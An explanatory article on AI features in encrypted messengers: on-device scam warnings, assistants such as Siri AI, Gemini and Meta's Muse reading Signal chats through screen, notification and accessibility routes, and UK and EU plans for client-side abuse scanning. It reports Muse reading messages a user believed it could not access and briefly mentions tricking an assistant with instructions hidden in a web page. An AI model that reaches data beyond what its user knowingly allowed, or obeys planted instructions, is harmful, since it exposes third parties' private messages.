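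Google has also begun moving some scam detection off the phone. On October 23, it started rolling out an optional mode called Enhanced Protection (Li, 2026, *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*). The mode uses larger Gemini models on Google's Private AI Compute servers to judge the intent of unknown senders (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). Google would have little reason to build this if the models on phones were good enough for every conversation.

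Meta, on the other hand, describes its small model as "effective without server-side components". Both companies could be right, since a message about an unpaid parcel fee is easier to recognize than a fraud that develops over weeks. But Enhanced Protection weakens the claim that scam warnings never need a server. A user who accepts it is relying on the platforms' case for sealed machines to get warnings that were supposed to work without them.

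Nudity warnings are easier to keep on the phone because the software needs to judge only the picture. Google (2024) announced Sensitive Content Warnings for Google Messages, which blur an image that may contain nudity and offer advice before the user decides whether to view it. A similar prompt appears before the user sends or forwards such an image. Google says it does not learn whether the phone has detected possible nudity. The feature is off by default for adults and on by default for users under 18.

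### Apple's alert to parents

Three years earlier, Apple had faced the harder question of whether a child's phone should tell the parents about a nudity warning. In August 2021, it announced Communication Safety for its Messages app. A model on the child's iPhone would check pictures for nudity, blur any it flagged and warn the child before they viewed or sent them.

Parents of children aged 12 and under could also choose to have the phone alert them if the child went ahead after the warning. The child would know this beforehand. The image analysis would still happen on the phone, and Apple would not see the pictures.

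That month, more than 90 civil society groups objected in an open letter coordinated by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organization. They argued that Apple was assuming the adult and child on a family account had a healthy relationship. If an abusive adult controlled the account, they said, an alert could endanger the child. The groups were especially worried about LGBTQ+ children with unsympathetic parents.

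Apple removed the alert before it released Communication Safety in the United States in December 2021. The phone still blurred the picture and offered help, and the child could choose to message a trusted adult, but the phone did not automatically notify anyone else. This changed who learned the model's result, though the model could work the same way in both versions.

The drawback of Apple's final design is that it leaves the child to decide whether to tell anyone. A nine-year-old under pressure from an adult may tap through a warning and tell no one, whereas the original alert might have brought in a parent who could help. "Chosen by the user" also means little for children, since a parent or a default setting usually determines whether the feature is on. For them, the claim that the feature is an aid depends mostly on the result staying on the phone.

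### Scams from people the user knows

Notebookcheck's *WhatsApp Scam Alert* objects that Meta's feature misses the most effective scams. If a criminal takes over Amira's account and asks Ben for an urgent loan, the model never checks the message because it comes from a contact. The feature would also miss a phone call that used a clone of her voice.

Scam Alert may still help earlier, before Amira loses her account. F-Secure's *Common WhatsApp scams and how to spot them* describes scammers who pose as a friend with a new number and ask for a WhatsApp verification code, which lets them hijack the account. Since that request comes from an unknown number, Amira's phone could warn her about it. Techlicious notes that WhatsApp has also introduced stricter account settings for people at high risk and warnings about suspicious requests to link a new device. None of these protects Ben once the criminal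 has Amira's account, and he can't turn them on for her.

Meta could close this gap by checking messages from contacts as well. If the result stays on the phone, defenders of local warnings can't easily object on privacy grounds, since by their own argument a model that processes Amira's messages for Ben reveals nothing to anyone else. The better reasons for leaving contacts out are practical. Relatives often ask each other for money or send codes for shared accounts, and warnings about such messages would soon annoy people into ignoring them. Leaving contacts out also reduces the harm if someone later repurposes the feature, because the software would not already be checking every family conversation.

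But contact status is a crude test of trust. Google points out that many scams start innocently and only later involve money. Someone running a romance scam may chat with Ben for weeks before asking for anything. If Ben saves the number in the meantime, the scammer becomes a contact, and the checks presumably stop before the request for money, when they would be most useful.

The button for trusting a chat has a similar weakness. Notebookcheck notes that people may have to decide under pressure, after a skilled scammer has drawn them in. The scammer could tell Ben to expect a warning and explain which button to press. On WhatsApp, his choice would permanently switch off warnings in that chat, whereas marking a message as "Not a scam" on a Pixel only pauses Scam Detection for that conversation. Meta could adopt the same rule without collecting more data, and Ben would get another warning if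 the conversation later turned to money.

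## The case against AI assistants that can read private chats

Scam Alert checks one kind of message, inside WhatsApp, for a purpose Meta has announced. A system assistant such as Siri AI or Gemini works outside the messenger and can use whatever the phone displays. Signal objects that this stops it from keeping its promise. Signal can encrypt Amira's message and publish the code that does so, but the operating system puts the decrypted text on Ben's screen. If the operating system also passes that text to an assistant, Signal can't control what happens to it.

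In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (2026), Signal's president, Whittaker, writes that text captured by an AI assistant goes to whatever local database or remote server the assistant is using at that moment. She calls this "an existential threat to Signal" because Signal can no longer guarantee privacy on its own. Security experts and hackers have examined Signal's code and encryption for over a decade, so users have to take little on trust. But once Siri or Gemini can read the screen, the guarantee also depends on what Apple or Google does with the text.

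Signal has always depended on these companies to some extent, because they wrote the software that displays every message. Either of them could have copied messages from the screen ten years ago, but that would have been a scandal. Reading the screen is now an advertised feature, and an assistant becomes more useful the more it can read.

An assistant that can read private chats also gives attackers a new target. Whittaker told Fortune that an *AI agent*, an assistant that carries out tasks for its user, would need access to Signal messages and contacts, and that this access "really nullifies our reason for being" (Nolan, 2025, *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*). A spy agency that can't break Signal's encryption could try to trick Ben's assistant instead, for example with instructions hidden in a web page.

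### How an assistant reaches a message

The most direct way for an assistant to read a private chat is from the screen. With Siri AI's Onscreen Awareness, Ben can call up Siri and ask about whatever he is looking at. Google's Gemini Intelligence has a similar feature, screen context, which can read the screen automatically.

An assistant can also read messages through notifications. When Amira's message arrives, Ben's phone may show its text in a preview, which any app with permission to read notifications can read without opening Signal. On Android, the Device Assistance setting gives Gemini this permission. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, reports that Gemini needs the same setting for basic tasks such as starting a timer. EFF therefore thinks most people already have it on.

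An assistant might also find messages or attachments in the device's files. Whittaker raises this possibility but doesn't name an assistant that has done it to Signal. A photo that Ben saves from a chat is easier to reach, because it becomes an ordinary file that other software may be able to open.

Accessibility permissions give software more access. They exist for people who can't see a screen or operate it in the usual way, so they let software read text and press buttons in other apps. An agent with these permissions can use Signal much as Ben does. Whittaker complains that the permissions have become a "skeleton key" for AI agents.

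Finally, a messenger can offer assistants an official connection, as WhatsApp does with Gemini. Signal doesn't offer one, and this is the only route it fully controls. It can block screenshots on some devices, but for the remaining routes it depends mostly on the operating system and the permissions Ben has granted.

### Meta's Muse and the Signal reminder

Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November. Reuters then reported on internal posts in which Meta employees described the agent's mistakes (Paul, 2026, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*). One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, although she said she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

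Reuters repeated the test with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research organization. Muse could read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone and through Apple's screenshot and accessibility tools on a Mac, but it could not read them on an iPhone (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*).

Meta called the employees' examples isolated incidents and said many were hallucinations, meaning the model had made things up. Hallucination doesn't explain the tests, in which Muse retrieved real messages. It could explain some of the other posts, such as one about a stranger's coffee table, and Reuters could not establish whether Muse was inventing data or exposing real data.

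According to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026), Meta said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. But if a Meta employee didn't realize what she had allowed, an ordinary customer is unlikely to realize it either. The employee's sister hadn't granted Muse any permission.

While Reuters was working on the story, Apple said a system update had restricted the accessibility route on Macs and introduced permissions meant for agents. Signal could not have made that change itself.

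### From Recall to Siri and Gemini

The first operating system AI that Signal blocked was Microsoft's Recall, on Windows. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a "photographic memory" for everything people do on their computers. It takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the pictures in a searchable database. After a backlash from security experts, Microsoft postponed and reworked it. The new version was opt-in and required Windows Hello, the system's sign-in check, according to Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall will fail to capture Signal chats*.

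Signal still considered Recall a threat, and in May 2025 it began blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default. It did this by marking the app's window as protected by digital rights management (DRM), which video services can use to make screenshots of films come out blank. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (2025), a post by jlund on Signal's blog, explains the change. Microsoft already excluded private browser windows from Recall by default, and jlund argued that messengers deserved at least as much care.

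On November 20, 2026, Signal announced similar protection for phones. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* describes how the protection works on each system, based partly on Signal's source code.

| Device | What Signal blocks | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 computer | All screenshots of the Signal window | On |
| iPhone with iOS 27 | All screenshots inside Signal and in the app switcher | On |
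| Android phone | All screenshots inside Signal | Turns on when Signal detects an assistant asking to read the screen |
| Mac | Nothing | No block available |

Android works differently because, on many phones other than Google's Pixel, Signal can't detect that a user has tried to take a screenshot while the block is on. The attempt would fail with no explanation. Signal therefore turns on the block automatically only when it detects an assistant, and shows a prompt that lets the user undo it. The prompt then doesn't appear again for 90 days. Users can also turn the block on in advance, which is safer because the automatic version misses any assistant that Signal doesn't recognize.

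Signal found no dependable way to block screenshots on the Mac. Apple's system lets apps protect themselves only against continuous recording, while most agents take single screenshots. This gap matters more in the European Union. Signal can block Siri AI on iPhones, but Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that EU users would get it on Macs and not, at launch, on iPhones or iPads.

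None of these blocks covers files, and blocking screenshots doesn't protect the text in notifications. Ben can hide message text in his notifications, but then he has to open Signal to find out whether a message is urgent.

The setting also blocks Ben's own screenshots, as well as an assistant's. To capture an address, or a threat he needs to show the police, he has to turn the protection off and remember to turn it back on. jlund acknowledged that on Windows, some screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor eyesight may not work properly with the block on. Someone who relies on such a tool may have to do without the protection altogether.

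### What Signal wants from the operating systems

Signal wants developers to have a simple, documented way to opt their apps out of AI access without making them worse for users. The opt-out would cover notifications, files and app interfaces as well as the screen. Signal also wants operating system companies to publish better technical documentation of how their assistants obtain and process data.

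Whittaker says Signal's developers have spent months doing forensic investigations of Android and iOS to find out what happens when an assistant reads an app. This supports the demand for documentation, since Signal can't block access it doesn't know about. It also means outsiders don't fully know how much the assistants take. Whittaker describes what the assistants can capture but gives no example of Apple or Google misusing a Signal chat. The Muse tests are better evidence of actual access, but they involved another company's agent.

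Apple and Google can answer that they protect sensitive requests on sealed servers, as Apple does with Private Cloud Compute. Whittaker replies that *confidential computing*, which means processing data inside TEEs, leaves the provider to decide how much privacy to guarantee, "if any". The provider chooses which requests go to a sealed server and can change that choice later. Anoni.net also points out that Siri AI can handle a question on the phone or in Private Cloud Compute, and that nothing on the screen shows which.

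Keeping everything on the device wouldn't fully satisfy Signal either. A local model with the right permissions, jlund warns, could scan someone's files and build a detailed profile for targeted advertising. Local AI can therefore still be harmful, particularly a general assistant, which isn't limited to one narrow task as Scam Alert is.

### How Apple, Google and Microsoft answer

Google and Microsoft declined to comment on Signal's announcement, and Apple did not immediately respond (Smalley, 2026, *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*). Judging by their settings and published documents, though, all three companies' position is that users decide what the assistant may read.

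Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* says a device may send Apple contextual data from other companies' apps, but only from apps that the user allows to work with Siri. Onscreen Awareness likewise responds when the user invokes Siri and asks. But it has become easier to invoke Siri by accident. Klosowski noted in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (2026) that Apple merged Siri with Spotlight, the iPhone's search tool, so someone who pulls down on the screen to find an app now also invokes Siri.

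When Siri AI launched in September 2026, users had to go through several settings to limit its access to an app, and neither they nor developers could block Onscreen Awareness for a single app. Apple changed this in October with iOS 27.2, which added a list called Excluded Apps. EFF had campaigned for such a control, and Klosowski welcomed it in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (2026).

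To use it, Ben opens the Siri settings and adds Signal to the list. Siri AI can then no longer access Signal's content or answer his questions about anything on the Signal screen. He gives up some convenience by excluding apps. If he excludes Apple's Messages app, for instance, Siri can't read his texts aloud or send replies.

Excluding Signal from Siri shuts out the assistant without disabling screenshots, which Signal's own block can't do. Ben could turn off Signal's block, exclude the app from Siri and still take screenshots. But the exclusion list applies only to Apple's assistant on his own device, and he has to know that it exists. He also has to exclude the app himself, whereas Signal wants developers to be able to do this for all their users at once.

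Google gives users less precise control. Gemini's list of connected apps is opt-in and doesn't include Signal. But Ben can turn off screen context only for all apps at once, and if he stops Gemini from reading notifications, he loses its timers. The "Ask about…" command, which lets him ask Gemini about the current screen, remains even when screen context is off.

Google's promises about what happens afterwards are also weaker. EFF found that Google keeps Gemini conversations for 72 hours even when the user has turned off activity storage. Google says it doesn't review these conversations or use them to improve its models, but EFF could see no technical barrier to stop it from doing so.

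Microsoft's best answer is that people have to turn Recall on. They can also filter out individual apps, and Signal's help page *Screen Security* recommends doing this or turning Recall off before disabling Signal's block. Developers can use the DRM mark, which according to Microsoft's documentation keeps a window out of Recall "or any other screenshot application". This is a real defense, but it also blocks the screenshots that users take themselves.

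Signal is still trying to persuade these companies. Whittaker writes that she is "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple are discussing with Signal how their systems should treat privacy-sensitive apps.

### Ben's assistant and Amira's messages

Encryption does not stop Ben from sharing Amira's messages with anyone. If his eyesight is failing, or he doesn't read her language well, an assistant that can read the chat may help him a lot. Whittaker told Fortune that "No one wants AI in their messaging app", but Nolan describes demand as mixed, with some interest in translation and summaries.

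Signal lets Ben turn the block off, so it doesn't have the final word on whether he may use such help, and it is hard to see why it should. It does warn him that turning the block off may expose his contacts' messages as well as his own.

Ben's right to ask Siri about one message is a weaker justification for software that reads every screen automatically. When he asks what a medical term means, he knows which message he is sharing. If he turned on screen context months ago to get help with a recipe, he has probably never considered whether it should read Amira's test result. Blocking screen access by default protects him from making a choice without realizing it, which the Meta employee's experience suggests people do.

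The default is harder to defend when Ben has turned on Siri AI because he wants it to help with his messages. Signal then overrides his choice until he finds the right setting. The Android version handles this better because it prompts Ben when an assistant is trying to read the screen, so he can see what he is deciding.

The block is useful to Amira in both cases. She loses nothing if Ben can't ask Siri about her message, and the block may prevent a copy from outlasting the chat. Suppose she has set her messages to disappear after a day. The Siri app in iOS 27 saves conversations by default and syncs them through iCloud, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything*. If Ben asks Siri about the test result, the answer could remain in his Siri history after Signal has deleted the message. Ben can set that history to delete automatically, but Amira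 can't change the setting for him.

These interests favor blocking by default, provided that Ben can easily reverse it, but not giving developers an absolute veto. A shop or social network could use that veto to keep a rival's assistant away from its customers while letting its own in. Access is already a competition issue in Europe, where Apple blames its delay of Siri AI on a dispute with regulators over how to support rival assistants safely.

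Operating systems could instead let developers set the default and let users change it. Apple already has most of what it would need to do this. It could let Signal start out on the Excluded Apps list, so that Siri couldn't read Ben's chats unless he removed Signal from the list, and he could still take screenshots. The same default would have to cover notifications, accessibility tools and other companies' agents. Otherwise, Muse could still read messages that Siri could not.

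## The case for making phones detect abuse

Signal wants Apple and Google to keep their software out of private chats, but the British government wants them to build in a check that works inside every app and blocks nude pictures on children's phones.

Ministers and child protection groups base their case on abuse that encryption makes hard to stop. Suppose a stranger pretends to be a 14-year-old girl, persuades Ben's son Sami to send a nude picture over WhatsApp, and then threatens to show it to his classmates unless he pays. WhatsApp's servers can't detect the picture because they carry only encrypted data, and Sami may be too ashamed to tell his father. That leaves Sami's phone as the place to detect the picture, since the stranger controls the other one.

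If Sami's phone had refused to take the picture, the stranger would have had nothing to threaten him with, and no employee or police officer would have needed to read a message. Defenders of Scam Alert argue that a check on the phone isn't surveillance if nobody else learns the result, and supporters of blocking can say the same. The two groups disagree about whether the user should have a choice. Apple's Communication Safety lets a child continue after a warning, but supporters of blocking want the phone to refuse because a 14-year-old under pressure is unlikely to weigh the warning well.

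### What the figures count

The British government relies on figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child abuse images online and works to have them removed. Children can use its Report Remove service to get help with nude pictures of themselves. Some report *sextortion*, which means threatening to share someone's sexual pictures unless they pay or send more. The service received 19 such reports in 2022 and 394 in 2025, according to the UK government's press release *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (September 9, 2026).

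These figures count requests for help, so they don't measure the number of victims. Some of the increase probably comes from more children knowing about the service, and children who tell nobody aren't counted.

The government also cites the IWF's finding that 91% of its reports of online child sexual abuse in 2024 contained "self-generated" content. The term covers pictures and videos that children took of themselves, often because someone tricked or threatened them. The percentage describes material the IWF could find, and most of its work concerns the web, so it doesn't show how much of that material first passed through an encrypted chat.

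The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* quotes a broader estimate that Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, gave Parliament. She said around 9,000 child sexual abuse offenses a year involve an online element. That element could be a nude picture or a conversation that led to a meeting, and an image filter would not have stopped the conversation.

Services without end-to-end encryption provide better evidence that it makes abuse harder to detect. *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, from the center-right EPP Group in the European Parliament, states that up to 99% of reports of child abuse material have come from platforms' voluntary searches. Those searches work only on content the platform can read. If the figure is roughly right, a service that adopts end-to-end encryption loses its main source of reports and has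 to depend on user reports and metadata.

The same group claims that Europe missed as many as 55,000 reports a day after the legal basis for these searches expired in April 2026. That estimate depends on the searches having stopped. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), an article on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, reported in June that some large companies had continued them. One widely shared picture can also produce many reports, so the number of reports is not a count of abused children or even of crimes.

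None of these figures measures how much abuse passes through encrypted messengers, and nobody can easily find out, because encryption hides the amount along with the content. The IWF's numbers show that offenders get children to produce pictures of themselves. That is a good reason to put a check in a child's camera, but a much weaker reason for phones to search adults' messages.

### Known images, new images and grooming

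Software can look for copies of known abuse images, assess previously unknown images, or check text for signs of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. The European Union's interim scanning rules, in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), treat the three methods differently. The rules apply only to services without end-to-end encryption, but they give a good idea of what reporting involves.

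| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Must a person confirm the finding before the company reports it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching known images | Copies of pictures already verified as abuse | New pictures | No |
| Classifying new images | Pictures that look like nudity or abuse | Abuse that involves no picture | Yes |
| Detecting grooming | Conversations with warning signs in the text | Conversations without those signs, and calls | Yes |

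Image-matching systems compare each picture's hash, its digital fingerprint, with a list of hashes of images that a child protection organization has verified. These systems commonly use a more tolerant kind of hash than the one that protects Scam Alert's model, so a resized copy still matches. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that the IWF considers the method effective and privacy-preserving and notes that it is already in use.

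Matching would not have helped Sami when he took the picture, because its hash was not on any list. If he later reported the picture and the IWF added the hash to a list, services could stop further copies, which matters a great deal to people whose pictures circulate for years.

A phone needs a classifier to catch an abuse picture the first time it appears. Recognizing nudity is simpler than recognizing abuse, which also takes some judgment about a person's age and the circumstances. The same picture of a toddler in the bath can be a family photo or part of an offender's collection. A law that requires only nudity detection avoids this problem, but phones would also flag a lot of harmless pictures.

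Grooming detection could catch abuse earliest, before the stranger asks for anything. But it also has to examine the most private material, because the software must process ordinary conversations to find the dangerous ones. The EU rules limit it to indicators such as a difference in age and the likely involvement of a child. They also forbid text-scanning technology that can "deduce the substance" of what people write. That restriction suits a crude pattern detector, but a modern language model would recognize grooming by processing the substance of the messages.

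Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson made the best-known technical case for scanning on the device in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). Both were senior officials at the time, Levy at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson at its parent agency, GCHQ, but they presented the paper as their own views, not government policy. They divided online abuse into several types, such as offenders trading images, strangers grooming children, and teenagers consensually sharing pictures. A tool that works against one type may not work against another.

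They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these situations. To counter grooming, they suggested a language model that runs entirely on the phone, warns the potential victim and encourages them to report the conversation. This is close to how Scam Alert works, and it shows that detecting abuse doesn't always require a phone to act against its owner's wishes. But it relies on the child to respond to a warning, a weakness the British government wants to remove.

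### Blocking a picture or reporting someone

Sami's phone can block a picture without sending the result anywhere, but a report has to go to somebody else, and usually somebody has to look at the picture.

Having a person check new images and suspected grooming is a sensible protection against mistakes, but it would be hard to reconcile with encryption. If an encrypted messenger required this check, the phone would have to send the company a readable copy of the picture or conversation for an employee to examine. The promise that a phone can flag abuse without a person reading messages therefore holds for blocking, and to some extent for known images, but not for new images or suspected grooming.

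Even with known images, the company would learn that a particular user's phone had found a match. End-to-end encryption is supposed to keep this kind of information from the company.

Governments still have a strong reason to want reports. A blocked picture protects Sami, but the stranger can move on to another child. Blocking also does nothing for a child whose abuser is holding the camera. A report might lead police to that child, and according to the EU regulation, voluntary reporting by companies helps to identify and rescue victims. A government can prevent children from sending pictures without receiving reports, but it needs them to find offenders.

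Britain's current plan focuses on blocking, while the EU is negotiating mainly over searches that lead to reports. Evidence for one approach doesn't necessarily justify the other.

### Britain's plan for children's devices

On June 8, 2026, the British government gave Apple and Google three months to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images on their devices. It threatened legislation and fines if they failed, and said that as a last resort it would explore criminal liability for technology executives.

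Nandy told the House of Commons on September 8 that both companies had made "significant commitments" but that these didn't match the scale of the problem. The government would therefore legislate. The press release the next day set out three principles:

- Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image, whether with the phone's camera or in an app from another company.
- The filters should be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything.
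- Users should be able to take, view or send nude images only after proving that they are adults.

The last principle affects far more people than the title of the policy suggests. A phone can't tell that its owner is 40, so it would have to treat Ben as a child until he proved his age, after which he could use it as before. If he didn't want to, the filter would stay on and might stop him from sending his doctor a picture of a rash. Apple and Google have raised this sort of example with ministers, along with holiday photos.

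The government could avoid burdening adults by applying the filter only to phones that a parent has registered as a child's. Many children would then have no protection, possibly including those whose parents are least attentive. A default filter protects children without their parents' help but burdens every adult who buys a phone, and the government has decided that the protection is worth that burden.

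The plan fits the problem in the IWF's figures fairly well, because it aims to stop children from producing the pictures. It wouldn't detect the stranger who contacted Sami, because he could verify that he was an adult and then send whatever he liked. Two adults trading abuse images could do the same. The plan also wouldn't help if Sami borrowed an old phone that the law didn't cover.

The government has promised a bill as soon as possible but has given no date. It has not decided which devices the law would cover, and its principles don't specify how people would prove their age. It is also considering a separate duty on apps that children use. If Apple and Google build the protections in the meantime, ministers will reconsider whether a law is necessary.

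Apple says it has offered nudity protection for children since 2021 and that the feature now works in some other companies' apps. It has told officials about plans to strengthen the feature. Google was "pleased to have made progress" but stressed privacy and access to information. Chris Sherwood, head of the children's charity NSPCC, wants the government to move faster. The Conservatives' spokesperson, Rebecca Paul, called the plan "a huge practical step" but complained that the details were vague.

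### Objections to the British plan

The statement *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026), dated the day the government set its deadline, argues that people should not have to prove their age or accept scanning to communicate. It also calls the promise to keep scanning on the device "cold comfort", because a government would define what the software looks for and could later add political speech or automatic reports. The likelihood of such additions depends on who can change the software and what a court or minister can order, but the objection to compulsory age checks applies as soon as the checks begin.

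The statement also argues that the plan would strengthen Apple, Google and Microsoft. This concern is reasonable because only the maker of an operating system can put a filter in the camera and in every app. The law would therefore require these companies to have the kind of access that Signal has been asking them to give up. Signal's complaint about assistants applies here too, and Parliament would forbid Apple and Google to exempt Signal.

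Unlike an assistant that reads a chat, which may send the text to a server and keep a record, a filter that only blocks pictures doesn't have to send or keep anything. The government's principles don't mention reporting. According to The Next Web, Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher at King's College London, told The Guardian that client-side scanning is "the least evil approach" but creates an infrastructure for scanning messages. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called child protection a noble goal but criticized the plan as a combination of digital ID checks and surveillance software.

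The government's September announcement doesn't mention privacy or answer these objections directly. Prime Minister Andy Burnham came closest when he said that companies should have to establish who is an adult, so that children don't have to protect themselves. That responds to people who would leave the choice to children, but it leaves open what will happen to the document or face scan Ben uses to prove his age, and what would stop a later government from widening the filter. The bill could address both concerns, for example by banning reports and limiting the filter to nudity.

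The critics instead propose better education, better-funded social services and stricter rules for AI companies. These could help children whom a filter would miss, but they work slowly, and none would have stopped Sami's phone from taking the picture that evening.

### Europe's retreat from compulsory scanning

In May 2022, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, put forward a regulation that would require messaging services to detect and report child sexual abuse. Opponents called it Chat Control. The draft covered known images, new images and grooming. Rudl (2026) explains in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that it also extended to encrypted messages through client-side scanning.

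The two bodies that must approve the law both rejected scanning encrypted messages. In its 2023 position, the European Parliament kept compulsory detection, but only on a judge's order and only for users or groups reasonably suspected of a link to abuse material.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, took two more years to reach a position, on November 26, 2025. According to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, Denmark tried to revive compulsory detection orders, even for encrypted services, while it chaired the Council that year, but gave up after strong opposition from several governments. The Council's position leaves scanning to the companies. Euronews (2025) reported that platforms such as Facebook Messenger and Instagram could still scan messages themselves. The Council also wanted the Commission to reconsider compulsory detection within three years of the law taking effect.

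This has led to a dispute between Parliament and the Council. Parliament would let a judge force a company to scan, but only for suspects. The Council would make scanning voluntary, but would let companies search everybody's unencrypted messages. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible, was disappointed by the Council's version and said he preferred Parliament's, according to Paulic in *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse*.

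Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the Council worries targeted searches would detect less abuse material than voluntary scanning does now. This is a serious objection to Parliament's position, since police may have no reason to suspect someone until a scan finds an image. Parliament's negotiators reply that a law permitting mass surveillance would not survive in court. Meister found in leaked minutes that the Council's own lawyers also regard general searches of private communication as unlawful.

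### The interim rules

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, so voluntary scanning needs an exemption. A temporary one had been in force since 2021, but Parliament refused to extend it in March 2026, and it expired on April 3.

The Council tried again, and on July 9, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject its text, 276 voted to keep it, and 17 abstained (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading*, 2026). The exemption survived because rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of all members, or 360 votes (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse online*, 2026).

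Parliament managed to add an exclusion for encrypted messages, which the Council accepted on July 23. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 is valid until April 3, 2028, and does not apply to communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". This wording excludes client-side scanning as well as scanning in transit. "Will be applied" covers a message that Amira is about to send, which is still plaintext on her phone, and "has been applied" covers the copy that Ben's phone has decrypted.

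The regulation also describes encryption as important for children's security. Confidential messages let a victim talk to a trusted adult or a lawyer, so both sides of this argument can appeal to child protection.

The exclusion may not last. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the Council reserved its position on the permanent law and thought the wording there might need clarification.

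### What the permanent law would allow

For most of 2026, the permanent law also seemed to exclude encrypted messages. In a note of May 26, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the presidency of the Council of the EU recorded a provisional agreement on a paragraph protecting encryption. According to the note, the paragraph excludes encrypted content, so it allows neither voluntary searches nor detection orders there. Meister concluded that client-side scanning had probably been dropped and called this a great success, if it held.

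Four weeks later, the presidency described the agreement differently. In a second note under the same title, the Council of the EU told ambassadors that the law would cover encrypted communications but would not undermine encryption or oblige anyone to decrypt data or provide access to it. The two descriptions could lead to different results, because a law that merely imposes no duty to open encrypted messages might still let a company choose to scan them on the phone.

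By the end of June, negotiators had agreed on almost everything except detection, according to *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026). Another round on September 29 failed to settle whether and how companies could scan private chats. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish campaign blog, summarizes a Council paper in which the presidency acknowledged that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages.

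A leaked German diplomatic cable of November 18 shows how much the governments disagreed among themselves. At least nine countries wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that civil society groups had found on TikTok. The videos are a good argument for better checks on TikTok, which can examine what people post there, but not for scanning encrypted chats. France presented the end of scanning in encrypted chats as a concession the governments had already made to Parliament.

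Ireland, which held the presidency in the second half of the year, then reopened the question. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, describes a proposal leaked on December 1 to remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning.

Ambassadors from the member states met on December 2 to discuss the Council's mandate. Reuter's article, published that afternoon, doesn't give their decision. The negotiators had planned to finish on December 8, but Reuter thought a deal by then was far from certain. Without a deal, the interim rules, which exclude encrypted messages, continue until April 2028.

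On the eve of the ambassadors' meeting, nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists published an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who has campaigned against the law for years, publicized the letter in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). The scientists' objection extends beyond encrypted messages, since a company that searches every message it can read also scans people whom nobody suspects.

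Under the Irish proposal, scanning messages in encrypted apps would be "voluntary" in the sense that the company may choose whether to do it. Signal would surely refuse, and its users would notice no difference. If Meta decided to scan WhatsApp messages on the phone, the law would treat that as voluntary even though neither Amira nor Ben had agreed to it. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that letting providers choose doesn't make mass surveillance compatible with the rule of law. He would allow searches of private messages only on a judge's order, against named suspects and for known material.

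## Does an AI feature break end-to-end encryption, and who has to agree to it?

If Meta scanned WhatsApp chats under the Irish proposal, neither Amira nor Ben would have agreed to it. Ben does ask for a chat summary himself, but other people wrote the messages he wants summarized, and WhatsApp assured them too that only the people in a chat can see its messages.

Read narrowly, that assurance means that encryption protects Amira's message only on its way to Ben's phone, and after that he can share it with anyone. Knodel and colleagues compare this to a letter in code. However well the sender encodes it, the friend who receives it can still show the decoded text to others. On this reading, an AI summary can't break the encryption, because the message was already decrypted on Ben's phone before he pressed the button.

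On a broader interpretation, a company that promises nobody else can read a message breaks that promise if it builds in its own tool for reading it. The two interpretations correspond to Green's distinction between a technical guarantee and a promise to users. On Cryptography Engineering, he imagines an iPhone that receives a message securely and then uploads the text to other servers, where Apple can decrypt it. Apple would be using E2EE "in the dullest technical sense", but Green asks whether it would still be keeping its promise that it can't decrypt the data.

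Defenders of the narrow reading can reply that Ben could paste the whole chat into ChatGPT anyway, which Knodel and colleagues agree wouldn't violate E2EE. But Ben would be acting alone, and WhatsApp would have kept its promise. A built-in button is different because the company that made the promise also makes disclosure routine and encourages people to use the button.

This is a good answer for WhatsApp, where one company makes the promise and builds the AI that reads the messages. It helps less when Siri reads a Signal chat, because Signal made the promise and Apple can say it never promised Signal's users anything.

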